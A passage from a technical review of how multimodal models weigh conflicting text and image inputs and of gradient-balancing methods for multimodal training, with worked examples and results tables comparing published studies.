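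Following the wrong channel can be dangerous. Deng and colleagues also asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. A phishing site can insert a false brand name into this code. When the code contained a false name, the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's stayed around 89%.

Asking models only about the image can be misleading, because a model that often gives the text's answer may simply be bad at separating the two sources. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) therefore also asks models to report what the text says when the image contradicts it. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) notes that a model may also give the text's answer because it prefers that answer regardless of where it appears. Swapping the two claims, so that the image supports what the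 text claimed before, distinguishes this preference from reliance on text.

### Strong evidence or a biased weighting

A model can follow the text in every conflict without being biased towards text. If the edge signal in the two-channel example were the text, the best predictor would weight both signals correctly and still have a text preference ratio of 100%.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two explanations. They describe a model's log-odds for the text answer over the image answer as

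$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

$\pi_0$ is the model's preference given only the question. The evidence $e_T$ is how far adding the text alone shifts that preference, and $e_V$ is the shift from adding the image alone. If the text and image were independent given the answer and the model weighted them correctly, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ would both be 1. A ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ above 1 indicates a bias towards text.

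Barua and colleagues tested four small open models from 2025 and 2026 on 2,765 conflict examples, blurring the images and replacing words in the texts by varying amounts. They fitted the two weights on inputs with at most one degraded channel, then predicted the models' preferences on new examples with both degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. Fixing both weights at 1 explained only 48% to 72%, so the models have biases. A rule that follows the more confident channel did even worse, which suggests that the models combine the channels instead of choosing one.

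The preferences shifted gradually with the quality of the inputs. Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image for documents and the text for street scenes and other everyday settings. Slight blurring, which makes small print unreadable, made it favour the text for documents too. Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger evidence in the text, which a bias can amplify or offset. Some models followed the text even though they gave more weight to visual evidence.

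Under this explanation, the model may still have a fault, but in a different place. The evidence $e_V$ measures what the model extracts from the image, not what the image contains. If training left the image encoder weak, $e_V$ would be small, and the model could follow the text without any bias in the weights. By the formula, it would be combining its evidence correctly, even though a better encoder could have supplied more. Comparing $e_V$ with the accuracy of a good image-only model would help show whether the image is uninformative or the model extracts too little from it.

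### Attention per token

*When Language Overrules* measures text dominance by attention. Models process text and images as sequences of units called tokens, and an image usually has many more of them than a question. With $A_T$ and $A_O$ for the total attention on text and on other tokens, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ for the number of tokens of each kind, the paper's index is

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

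In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token, but the image tokens together received 54% of the attention. As with attribution shares, which channel appears dominant can depend on whether the values are summed or averaged over tokens.

The paper attributes text dominance mainly to redundant tokens, which spread attention thinly. Repeating the non-text tokens ten times, without adding information, raised the index from 1.2 to 8.7 for an audio model, from 3.5 to 16.3 for a time-series model and from 0.20 to 1.35 for a graph model. But ten times as many tokens would raise the index tenfold even if the total attention on each channel stayed the same. The index rose by less than that in all three models, so the share of total attention on text fell. The experiment shows that the index depends on the number of tokens,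 but not that repetition makes a model rely more on text.

Removing image tokens gives a similar result. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, discarding the least informative 90% of them lowered the index from 15.6 to 3.5, while accuracy hardly changed (33.2% before and 33.7% after). By the same arithmetic, the ratio of total attention on text to total attention on the image more than doubled. Discarding tokens reduces the computation the model needs, but the lower index is not evidence that the model relies less on text.

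The paper's finding that the model used images least on the questions that most needed them also depends on this index. In the fifth of questions with the highest index, removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%, so the model clearly relied on the image for those questions. High attention per text token is therefore not a reliable sign that the model isn't using the image.

### Causes and corrections

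Deng and colleagues suggest that text preference comes from the large amount of text-only training data. Their upper bound on the error for multimodal inputs includes a term proportional to $N/(N+M)$, where $N$ is the number of text-only examples and $M$ the number with several channels. This ratio is close to 1 for most of these models. An upper bound on error does not predict which channel a model will follow when the channels conflict.

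Model size and input order also affected the text preference ratio in their experiments. In LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters lowered the ratio from 86% to 68%. In another model, placing the text before the image raised it. Instructing Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text had little effect, lowering its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Fine-tuning on data that included contradictory text worked much better. Deng and colleagues used 1,000 examples, divided equally between text-only tasks, ordinary image questions, and image questions with correct, contradictory or irrelevant text. On new questions from VQA v2 with contradictory text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. With correct text, both models' accuracy fell by about 5 points, so they also made less use of helpful text.

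The improvement partly carried over to datasets that were not used for fine-tuning. The figures below are averages over correct, contradictory and irrelevant text:

| Test data | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before and after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 51.1% and 56.2% | 80.8% and 89.0% |
| Mathematics with figures | 41.0% and 41.6% | 53.9% and 57.2% |
| Website brands | 46.4% and 72.3% | 81.9% and 88.8% |

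The gains on website brands are the best evidence of generalisation, because the misleading text there is HTML code rather than an image description. LLaVA-NeXT-7B hardly improved on mathematics. In all these tests the image supports the correct answer, so a model could also improve by relying less on text in general. Testing the fine-tuned models on conflicts where the text is right and the image is blurred or misleading would show whether they had learned to judge which source is more reliable.

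## Balancing the training signal between channels

Unlike fine-tuning on contradictory text, balancing methods usually change the training signal rather than the data, so that the weaker channel's encoder learns more. They often raise accuracy on in-distribution test sets, in some studies by more than ten percentage points. But the gains differ widely between studies of the same method, and on some datasets they are close to zero. Beyond some point, making the channels more equal stops helping and can reduce accuracy.

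### What balance means

Perfect balance on Xu and colleagues' measure, which compares the network's accuracy with each channel alone, is not always desirable. In the two-channel example, the model already extracts all the useful information in the data, yet the imbalance is 0.10 (95% against 85%). The only way to remove it is to make the edge encoder worse. If the encoder's output matched the label in only 85% of cases, the imbalance would be zero, but accuracy with both channels would fall from 95% to 85%.

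It is more useful to compare each encoder with a network trained on the same channel alone. Balancing can raise accuracy if joint training left the weaker encoder worse than that network and if improving the encoder would change some decisions. In the two-channel example, a better node encoder would not change any decisions, because the best predictor follows the edge signal whenever the two channels disagree.

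Studies of balancing methods almost always measure in-distribution accuracy. For example, *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) randomly splits the clips in CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, so the same 91 actors probably appear in both the training and the test data. A gain on such a test set is not evidence that the network has stopped using a shortcut.

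### Weighting separate losses

Gradient-Blending, a method from 2020, gives each channel its own prediction and its own loss, in addition to the loss of the combined prediction. Training minimises a weighted sum of these losses. To set the weights, the method compares two points in training. Let $G_k$ be the fall in the loss of prediction $k$ on held-out data, and let $O_k$ be the growth of the gap between its held-out loss and its training loss. Then

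$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k \mathcal{L}_k, \qquad w_k \propto \frac{G_k}{O_k^2}$$

$G_k$ measures generalisation and $O_k$ measures overfitting. Suppose the held-out loss falls by 0.2 for text and 0.1 for video, while the gap between training and held-out loss grows by 0.2 for text and 0.05 for video. The weights for text and video are then in the ratio 5 to 40. Video gets eight times the weight of text, although it improved only half as much, because it overfitted far less.

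Separate losses also avoid the shared error term that holds back the weaker encoder in joint training.

### Slowing the dominant encoder

On-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM) keeps the single joint loss and reduces the gradient of whichever encoder is ahead. It is designed for late fusion, where the output is a sum of one term per channel. For each example $i$ in a batch, the method treats channel $m$'s own term as a prediction and records the probability $s_i^m$ that it gives to the correct class. With two channels, the ratio for channel 1 and the factor applied to its gradient are

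$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i s_i^1}{\sum_i s_i^2}, \qquad k = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha \tanh(\rho - 1) & \text{if } \rho > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The extended version, OGM-GE (for "generalisation enhancement"), adds random noise $h$ with the same covariance as the batch gradient $g$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(k\,g + h)$$

Wei and colleagues add the noise because reducing the gradient also reduces its random variation between batches, and they believe this variation helps networks generalise. The added noise more than restores it, raising the variance to $k^2 + 1$ times its ordinary value. The variance therefore doubles even for the weaker channel, whose gradient the method does not reduce.

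#### One update with numbers

In the two-channel example with a step size of 0.1, $\alpha = 0.8$ and the noise left out, the edge weight is 0.135 and the node weight 0.035 after the first ordinary step, so the signals contribute 0.405 and 0.035 to the output. The average probability of the correct label is 0.590 from the edge term and 0.506 from the node term. Their ratio is 1.17, which scales the edge gradient by 0.87.

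| | Ordinary step | OGM step |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| New edge weight | 0.238 | 0.225 |
| New node weight | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Node gradient at the next step | 0.228 | 0.234 |

The node weight gains nothing from this update, but its next gradient is about 2% larger because the slower edge signal leaves more error to correct. Such differences can add up over many steps.

The ratio shows which channel is ahead, but not whether the next gradient will raise or lower that channel's weight. With the larger step size of 1 used earlier in the example, the edge weight overshoots to 1.35, and its next gradient is −0.107, which would bring it back down. The ratio is then 1.67 and the factor is 0.53, so OGM nearly halves a correction that would reduce the edge channel's dominance.

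Multiplying a gradient by a positive factor also does not change where it is zero. The logistic model has a single minimum, so OGM without noise ends at the same weights as ordinary training and follows the edge signal in every conflict. Deep networks have many minima, and slowing one encoder can change which one the network reaches. Any lasting benefit of OGM has to come from reaching a different minimum, from the noise, or from stopping training at a better time.

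#### Other measures of which channel is ahead

Adaptive gradient modulation (AGM) replaces OGM's score with one based on Shapley values. For two channels, and with a combined output of zero when both are absent, the output credited to channel 1 is

$$f^1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, 0) + f(x_1, x_2) - f(0, x_2)\big]$$

AGM compares the losses of the outputs credited to each channel and scales the gradients accordingly. If the network adds one term per channel and absent inputs contribute nothing, $f^1$ is channel 1's term, the same quantity that OGM uses. The two scores differ when the network combines its channels in other ways. For example, if the output is the product $x_1 x_2$, AGM credits each channel with half of it.

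Prototypical modal rebalance (PMR) computes a prototype, or typical representation, of each class for each channel. It measures how well a channel separates the classes by comparing how close examples lie to the prototype of their own class and to those of other classes. It then changes the training loss to speed up learning in the channel that separates the classes less well.

### Training encoders in turn or starting them again

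Multimodal learning with alternating unimodal adaptation (MLA) trains one encoder at a time on its own predictions, so that the dominant channel cannot reduce the other's gradient. It then combines the channels with weights that vary between examples. ReconBoost also alternates between encoders, but trains each one to correct the errors that the others leave. This objective alone would again give the weaker channel the small gradient it gets in joint training, so ReconBoost adds a term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

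Training channels separately works well in the two-channel example, where the errors are independent given the label. The signals get their correct log-odds, 2.94 and 1.73, and the sum is the best predictor. But if the node signal copied the edge signal's sign, both would get log-odds of 2.94, and adding them would give 99.7% confidence when the true accuracy is 95%. Separate training would fail in a balanced exclusive-or task, where neither channel alone predicts the label.

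Another method, diagnosing and re-learning, partly resets encoders during training. It moves each encoder's parameters back towards their initial values, $\theta \leftarrow (1-a)\,\theta + a\,\theta_0$, with the strength $a$ based on how well that encoder's outputs separate the classes. Resetting the dominant encoder reduces the network's dependence on it, and resetting the weaker one is meant to stop it from memorising noise.

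These methods treat each encoder as a unit. In *AIM*, Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue that some layers and parameters within an encoder learn more slowly than others, so slowing the entire dominant encoder also slows parts of it that still need training. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of actions that can be both seen and heard, OGM-GE raised the accuracy of the weaker video encoder from 30.4% to 34.6% but lowered that of the audio encoder from 58.6% to 55.8%.

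AIM divides each encoder into blocks and extracts the poorly trained parameters of each block into an auxiliary copy. It trains the original and auxiliary blocks together, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the block's performance score, so a block that scores 0.4 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 0.8. Depths at which the channels differ more also get more weight.

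### Reported gains over joint training

Shen and colleagues report that, compared with joint training, AIM raised accuracy by 13.85 points on CREMA-D (from 67.47% to 81.32%), by 7.36 on Kinetics-Sounds and by 10.09 on UCF-101, a human-action dataset whose channels are colour video and optical flow. On Kinetics-Sounds, AIM's video encoder almost matched a network trained on video alone, and its audio encoder did better than one trained on audio alone. The method therefore seems to have improved the weaker channel without harming the dominant one.

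The comparison does not report variation between training runs, and its baseline on UCF-101 was low. Joint training scored 67.3%, compared with 80.5% in Wei and colleagues' study and 81.8% in Xu and colleagues', both higher than the 77.4% reached with AIM. The set-ups differ, so this does not show that AIM is ineffective, but part of its ten-point gain may come from compensating for a weaker training procedure.

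In BalanceBenchmark, Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison, running 17 methods on seven datasets with the same training settings for every method on a given dataset. The table shows test accuracy in percent for seven of the methods on five of the datasets. CMU-MOSEI contains opinion videos with text, audio and video channels, and VGGSound pairs everyday sounds with video.

| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF-101 | CMU-MOSEI | VGGSound |
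|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single channel | 59.4 | 55.1 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 41.3 |
| Joint training | 65.5 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-Blending | 71.6 | 68.8 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 51.4 |
| OGM | 67.8 | 67.0 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 48.3 |
| AGM | 71.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 49.1 |
| PMR | 67.2 | 67.1 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 50.4 |
| ReconBoost | 74.0 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 47.3 |
| MLA | 72.3 | 69.1 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 50.0 |
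| Re-initialisation | 71.0 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 78.7 | 48.1 |

Across all 17 methods, 110 of 116 results were above joint training. The gain averaged 5.6 points on CREMA-D, about 2.5 on Kinetics-Sounds and UCF-101, and about one point on each of the other four datasets. The smallest gains are hard to judge individually without figures for the variation between runs, but chance alone would not put nearly all the results above joint training.

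On CMU-MOSEI, a network given only text scored 80.6%, higher than one trained jointly on all three channels. Only three of the 16 methods tested there did better than text alone. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from repairing damage caused by joint training, and little came from new information in audio or video.

### When more balance lowers accuracy

Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of two methods, AGM and Gradient-Blending, on CREMA-D and measured how accuracy changed with imbalance. Reducing a strong imbalance raised accuracy at first, but the most balanced networks were less accurate than moderately balanced ones, and could be less accurate than networks trained jointly in the ordinary way.

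Their explanation is that channels hold different amounts of information, so pushing hard for equality makes the network undervalue the more informative one. The two-channel example shows the same effect when the edge encoder deteriorates to the level of the node signal. But the experiment covers only two methods on one dataset, and changing a method's strength also changes other aspects of training, such as the effective step size.

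Results for individual channels suggest that balance is not even a reliable sign of a gain. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, report how accurate several networks were on CREMA-D with audio alone, video alone and both:

| Training | Audio | Video | Both | Difference between channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 62.0% | 38.6% | 70.8% | 23.4 points |
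| Gradient-Blending | 62.4% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 3.0 points |
| PMR | 63.0% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 8.2 points |
| AGM | 63.3% | 37.5% | 77.9% | 25.8 points |

Gradient-Blending brought the two channels' accuracies close together, but AGM had the highest accuracy when both channels were used, even though it left video slightly worse than before. AGM's gain must therefore come from something other than better video performance, perhaps a better combination of the two channels. The figures do not include variation between runs, but the differences are large.

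### A test on sentiment data

Most favourable results come from audio and video. Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, tested balancing methods on CMU-MOSEI and the smaller CMU-MOSI, where text usually dominates. They used the same simple late-fusion network throughout, searched for the best learning rate for each method, and averaged accuracy over five random seeds. The test data were again in distribution. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to plain late fusion:

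| Training | Audio and video, MOSI | Audio and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (accuracy) | 54.93% | 32.55% | 74.35% | 43.99% |
| OGM | −1.63 | +0.12 | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
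| Encoders trained separately first | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

No balancing method improved on late fusion in all four columns. With text and video, most changes were positive but small, and training the encoders separately before joint fine-tuning did better than every balancing method. OGM-GE was worse than OGM in every column, so the added noise did not help here. With all three channels, ReconBoost gained 0.22 points on MOSI and lost 0.04 on MOSEI.

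Kaffeza and colleagues suggest that the apparent gains may be no larger than the variation between seeds. That is plausible, but their tables do not report it. The results support the claim that none of the methods is reliably better, but they do not rule out a real gain of about half a point with text and video.

The audio and video columns are weaker evidence against balancing. The networks may have learned very little from either channel, in which case shifting the training signal between them cannot help much. In a later two-class test on MOSI, accuracy with audio and video was the same 42.23% for four ways of weighting the channels, including the best weights the researchers could find using the test labels. Identical scores below chance suggest that the network gave almost every example the same answer.

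### Fitting speed and usefulness

Kaffeza and colleagues attribute these failures to a mistake in how the methods decide which channel needs help. OGM, AGM, PMR and ReconBoost use losses, gradients or probabilities from the training data. A channel can have a low training loss because it is informative, because its encoder has memorised the examples, or because it contains a shortcut. A large gradient can mean useful learning or instability. In their view, these quantities measure how quickly a channel fits the training data, but balancing should be based on how much the channel contributes to correct predictions on new data.

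They add that a channel's own loss does not reveal whether its errors coincide with those of the other channel. For an average of several predictors, the combined loss is approximately

$$\text{combined loss} \approx \text{average individual loss} - \text{diversity}$$

where diversity measures how much the predictors disagree. Two channels with the same loss can be exact copies, in which case neither adds anything to the other, or can make independent mistakes and be much better together.

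A synthetic experiment supports the first part of this argument. The researchers built two tasks, each with one channel that the network learned quickly and one that it learned slowly. In the first task, the fast channel was informative in both training and testing. In the second, it predicted the label perfectly in training but not in testing, and this was the study's only test under distribution shift. OGM-GE strongly suppressed the fast channel in both tasks. It lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% in the first task and left it at 10.1% in the second.

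The method could not distinguish a useful channel from a misleading one. In the second task, even suppressing the correct channel was not enough, because the slowed network could still fit every training example with the fast channel, as in the two-crescents experiment.

An experiment with an exclusive-or pattern is less convincing. Neither channel was informative alone, and OGM reduced the combined network's accuracy from 88% to 76%. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that both channels had the same training loss, so OGM modulated them equally and disrupted their joint learning. But by OGM's formula, equal scores give a ratio of 1 and a factor of 1, which leaves both gradients unchanged. Small random differences between batches would change the factor only slightly, for example to 0.98 at a ratio of 1.02 and $\alpha = 0.8$. The drop may be real, but it needs another explanation, such as variation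 between runs.

Their proposed remedy is to judge channels by their performance on held-out data, and their own results give it little support. They froze trained encoders and chose the weight of each channel in the final sum, either from training losses or from validation accuracy:

| Data | Weights from training loss | Weights from validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MOSI, text and video | 80.03% | 79.88% |
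| MOSI, all three channels | 79.57% | 79.57% |
| MOSEI, text and video | 83.60% | 83.43% |
| MOSEI, all three channels | 81.45% | 81.54% |

Held-out accuracy was no better than training loss as a guide to combining encoders that were already trained. The researchers also used held-out data during training, computing the scores of OGM-GE, AGM and PMR on a separate development set. This made the scores more stable but did not consistently improve accuracy.

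Kaffeza and colleagues also estimate how much a network could gain by choosing new weights for each example. If it chose weights that gave the right answer whenever such weights existed, accuracy with three channels would rise from 79.9% to 88.6% on MOSI and from 81.8% to 89.6% on MOSEI. No real method can be expected to reach this upper limit, because choosing the weights this way requires knowing the answer. In the two-channel example, the same calculation would give 99.25%, since at least one signal is right that often. The best possible predictor gets only 95%, because the input doesn't show which signal is wrong.

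### Why the results differ

Differences between the methods cannot explain the conflict, because the same method also gives different results in different studies. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, ran several methods again in one shared set-up. Together with the studies above, this gives five results for CREMA-D. The first, second and fourth columns of figures are accuracies in percent:

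| Study | Joint training | OGM or OGM-GE | Gain | AGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 66.9 | 74.6 | +7.7 | not tested | |
| Vo and colleagues | 61.6 | 69.1 | +7.6 | 57.4 | −4.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.5 | 67.8 | +2.3 | 71.6 | +6.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 67.5 | 69.0 | +1.5 | 70.2 | +2.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 70.8 | 71.1 | +0.3 | 77.9 | +7.0 |

AGM gained seven points in one study and lost four in another.

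#### Optimiser and tuning

The optimiser is one likely cause. With plain gradient descent, halving an encoder's gradient halves its step. Adam instead divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$. If the gradient is multiplied by a constant $k$, the constant cancels out, since $k\,m/\sqrt{k^2 v} = m/\sqrt{v}$. Vo and colleagues note that Adam absorbs most of the effect of this scaling.

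Kaffeza and colleagues used Adam for their main comparison, which would explain why OGM and AGM made so little difference there. Xiong and colleagues also used Adam, and OGM-GE gained only 0.3 points. But AGM gained 7.0 there, so the optimiser cannot be the only cause. ReconBoost and PMR, which change the losses rather than only scaling gradients, did not do reliably better on the sentiment data either. With text and video on MOSEI, ReconBoost gained 0.79 points under Adam but lost 0.09 under plain gradient descent.

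Ordinary training choices can matter as much as the balancing method. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 raised the CREMA-D accuracy of joint training without balancing from 61.9% to 66.9%. A balancing method with well-chosen settings can therefore appear to gain several points over a poorly tuned baseline. Unsuitable settings can also make competing methods look worse than they are. Vo and colleagues changed the network but kept the published settings of other methods, and they suggest that this change of set-up may be why AGM scored below joint training.

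#### What the weaker channel can add

The information in the weaker channel is another cause. Vo and colleagues tested OGM-GE on CREMA-D with one video frame per clip and with three. The two extra frames raised accuracy from 60.3% to only 61.6% with joint training, but from 62.5% to 69.1% with OGM-GE. Joint training had apparently left most of the additional visual information unused. This fits the view that balancing helps when the weaker channel contains information the network has not yet learned.

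Studies that use the same dataset may also present it so differently that the dominant channel changes. On CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues found audio alone more informative than video alone (audio 61.4%, video 50.9%), while Shen and colleagues found the opposite (audio 63.2%, video 68.2%).

To measure what each encoder has learned, Vo and colleagues attach a probe to it, a small linear classifier that reads the encoder's output but sends no gradient back. The gap between the probes' accuracies after joint training served to sort seven datasets into high and low imbalance, with a threshold of 0.15. The results for each dataset are averages over five seeds, in percent:

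| Dataset | Probe gap | Joint training | OGM-GE | Probe-guided | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 0.268 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| CMU-MOSI | 0.222 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| CH-SIMS (sentiment) | 0.178 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Twitter15 (sentiment) | 0.150 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| Sarcasm | 0.076 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.8 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 0.038 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
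| AVE (audio-visual events) | 0.017 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

OGM-GE helped most where the probe gap was largest and lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets with low imbalance. But CMU-MOSI gained almost nothing despite having nearly as large a gap as CREMA-D, because its audio and video add little to the text. A probe gap can mean that an encoder has learned too little or that its channel adds little useful information, and Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two in advance. After training with both methods, the weaker channel's probe accuracy had risen by 9.4 points on CREMA-D, but the weaker channels' representations had hardly changed on the sentiment datasets.

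Their own method increases the weaker encoder's gradient instead of reducing the dominant one's. For channel $m$ with probe accuracy $P_m$, the factor is

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{P_{\max} - P_m}{P_{\max} - P_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

up to a maximum of 2. Vo and colleagues describe the boost as fading when the channels are balanced. With two channels, though, the fraction for the weaker one is close to 1 unless the gap is about as small as $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ were 0.0001, a gap of one percentage point would still produce 99% of the full boost. In practice, the formula works more like a switch than a graded response.

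This method, when used alone, had the highest average on all four datasets with low imbalance, but on three of them its lead over joint training was smaller than the variation between seeds. The researchers appear to have chosen the training epoch by its test accuracy, which would make all the results somewhat too high. The best-supported finding is that adding the boost to OGM-GE improved results on CREMA-D. The gain was 2.3 points with five seeds and 1.6 points with 15, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

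#### Dataset size

Slowing an encoder can be harmful when the dataset is small. On AVE, which has about 3,300 training clips, combining OGM-GE with the boost gained 0.7 points when the encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but lost 4.6 points when they started from random weights. Without pretraining, both encoders were undertrained, and slowing either one made this worse. The boost alone gave a slight gain in both cases, so OGM-GE probably caused the loss.

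Dataset size alone does not predict the gain from rebalancing. CREMA-D often shows the largest improvements, with fewer than 7,000 training clips. In BalanceBenchmark, the average gain was only one point on VGGSound, which has about 170,000 clips for training and validation.

### Setting unequal targets

If channels differ in what they can contribute, a balancing method should aim for unequal contributions. Xiong and colleagues give each channel an "intrinsic information budget". They train a separate network on each channel and calculate how confident its predictions are on average, where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. A softmax then turns these values into shares:

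$$B_m = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - H(p_m)\big], \qquad \beta_m = \frac{e^{B_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{B_j/\tau}}$$

For well-calibrated networks in the two-channel example, $B$ equals the information that each signal alone provides, which is 0.71 bits for the edge signal and 0.39 for the node signal. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.07$, the edge channel's share becomes 99%, although that channel has only 63% of the influence on log-odds in the best predictor. A learned component adjusts the shares for each example, but it would have to correct a very large initial imbalance.

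The objection about fitting and usefulness also applies to the budget, because the budget measures confidence on training examples. A network that has memorised those examples is confident about all of them, even if the channel is little help in predicting new cases.

Compared with joint training, the complete method raised accuracy from 64.6% to 76.0% on Kinetics-Sounds, from 70.8% to 86.5% on CREMA-D and from 69.7% to 78.2% on AVE. In Xiong and colleagues' own table, a competing method, GGDM, reached 87.1% on CREMA-D, although they say theirs was the best on all three datasets. The budgets contributed little, since replacing them with equal shares lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Removing the step that aligns the weaker channel with the dominant channel's class prototypes lowered it by 2.7 to 4.1 points.

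A target can also come from held-out data, as Kaffeza and colleagues recommend. Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, train one network for several tasks and calculate each channel's Shapley value for each task from validation performance. They set negative values to zero and divide by the total to obtain a relevance $R_{t,k}$ of channel $k$ for task $t$. The parameters that belong to channel $k$ then learn from the loss

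$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \sum_t R_{t,k}\,\alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is larger for tasks on which the network does badly. With the Shapley values from the two-channel example, 0.275 and 0.175, the edge channel's relevance would be 0.61 and the node channel's 0.39. This is the reverse of OGM, since the channel that already contributes more gets the larger gradient. A weaker channel that is merely undertrained would have a low Shapley value and therefore learn even more slowly.

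On a corpus of everyday Japanese conversation, MOSAIC's average F1 score over four tasks was 7.4 points higher than that of a network with ordinary fusion. But besides using relevance weights, MOSAIC gives each channel its own attention heads and parameters, so the gain does not show whether the weights helped. Training the same architecture with equal weights would isolate their effect.

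## Correcting reliance so that accuracy holds under shift

Balancing methods usually aim at higher accuracy on familiar data. To restore generalisation, a correction has to win back the accuracy that a model loses when a cue stops predicting the label. The recovery fraction measures how much of that loss it wins back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{corrected}} - A_{\text{uncorrected}}}{A_{\text{reference}} - A_{\text{uncorrected}}}$$

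The recovery fraction measures how much of the accuracy gap between the uncorrected model and a reference model is closed by a correction. All three accuracies come from the same shifted test set. The reference is a model without the shortcut, such as one trained on data in which the cue is random. A fraction of 0 means the correction gained nothing, and 1 means the corrected model is as accurate as the reference. In Kaffeza and colleagues' synthetic test with a misleading channel, gradient modulation left accuracy at 10.1%, so its recovery fraction was 0.

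### What recovery costs in the two-channel example

The uncorrected model in the two-channel example scores 50% under shift. The node-only model scores 85% and serves as the reference, so there are 35 points to recover.

A model that adds up weighted signals follows whichever signal contributes more. At the training optimum, the edge signal contributes 2.94 and the node signal 1.73. A correction that moved these values to 2.4 and 2.2 would cut the edge channel's attribution share from 63% to 52% but change no decisions, so its recovery fraction would be zero. Once the node signal contributes more, the recovery fraction jumps to 1 and in-distribution accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

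A more flexible model might follow the node signal in only some conflict examples. If it does so in a random share $\lambda$ of them, its accuracy is $50 + 35\lambda$ percent under shift and $95 - 10\lambda$ percent in distribution. The recovery fraction then equals $\lambda$, and each tenth of recovery lowers in-distribution accuracy by one point. Any recovery raises expected accuracy only if the shifted conditions occur more than 22% of the time.

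Equalising the channels' learning speeds cannot restore accuracy here, because the best fit to the training data still relies on the edge signal. A successful correction has to give that signal less weight than the training data justify, which requires a reason from outside those data to distrust it.

### Measuring recovery on graphs

Published results rarely include a suitable reference model. One exception is *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced causal attention learning (CAL), the method that Zhang and colleagues later extended with edge features. Sui, Lin and colleagues generated 8,000 graphs, each made of a motif and a base. The motif (a house, cycle, grid or diamond) determined the class, and the base was either a tree or another kind of random graph. In one biased training set, 90% of the house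 graphs had a tree base, compared with 10% of the graphs in the other classes. In the test set, the base was unrelated to the class.

The researchers also trained networks on unbiased data, which supplies the reference. The last column below follows from their accuracies:

| Architecture | Ordinary, biased data | CAL, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | CAL, unbiased data | Recovery fraction |
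|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 95.1% | 1.48 |
| GIN | 89.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 0.79 |
| GAT | 87.6% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 96.7% | 0.97 |

GCN's fraction is above 1 because CAL also improves networks that have no shortcut to unlearn. The same effect makes GAT's 0.97 misleading. CAL raised GAT's accuracy by 4.9 points after biased training, but also by 4.0 points after unbiased training. Biased training lowered GAT's accuracy by 5.1 points without CAL and by 4.1 points with it. For GIN, CAL reduced this loss from 7.1 points to 1.7. A recovery fraction is therefore more informative when reported with the method's gain on unbiased data.

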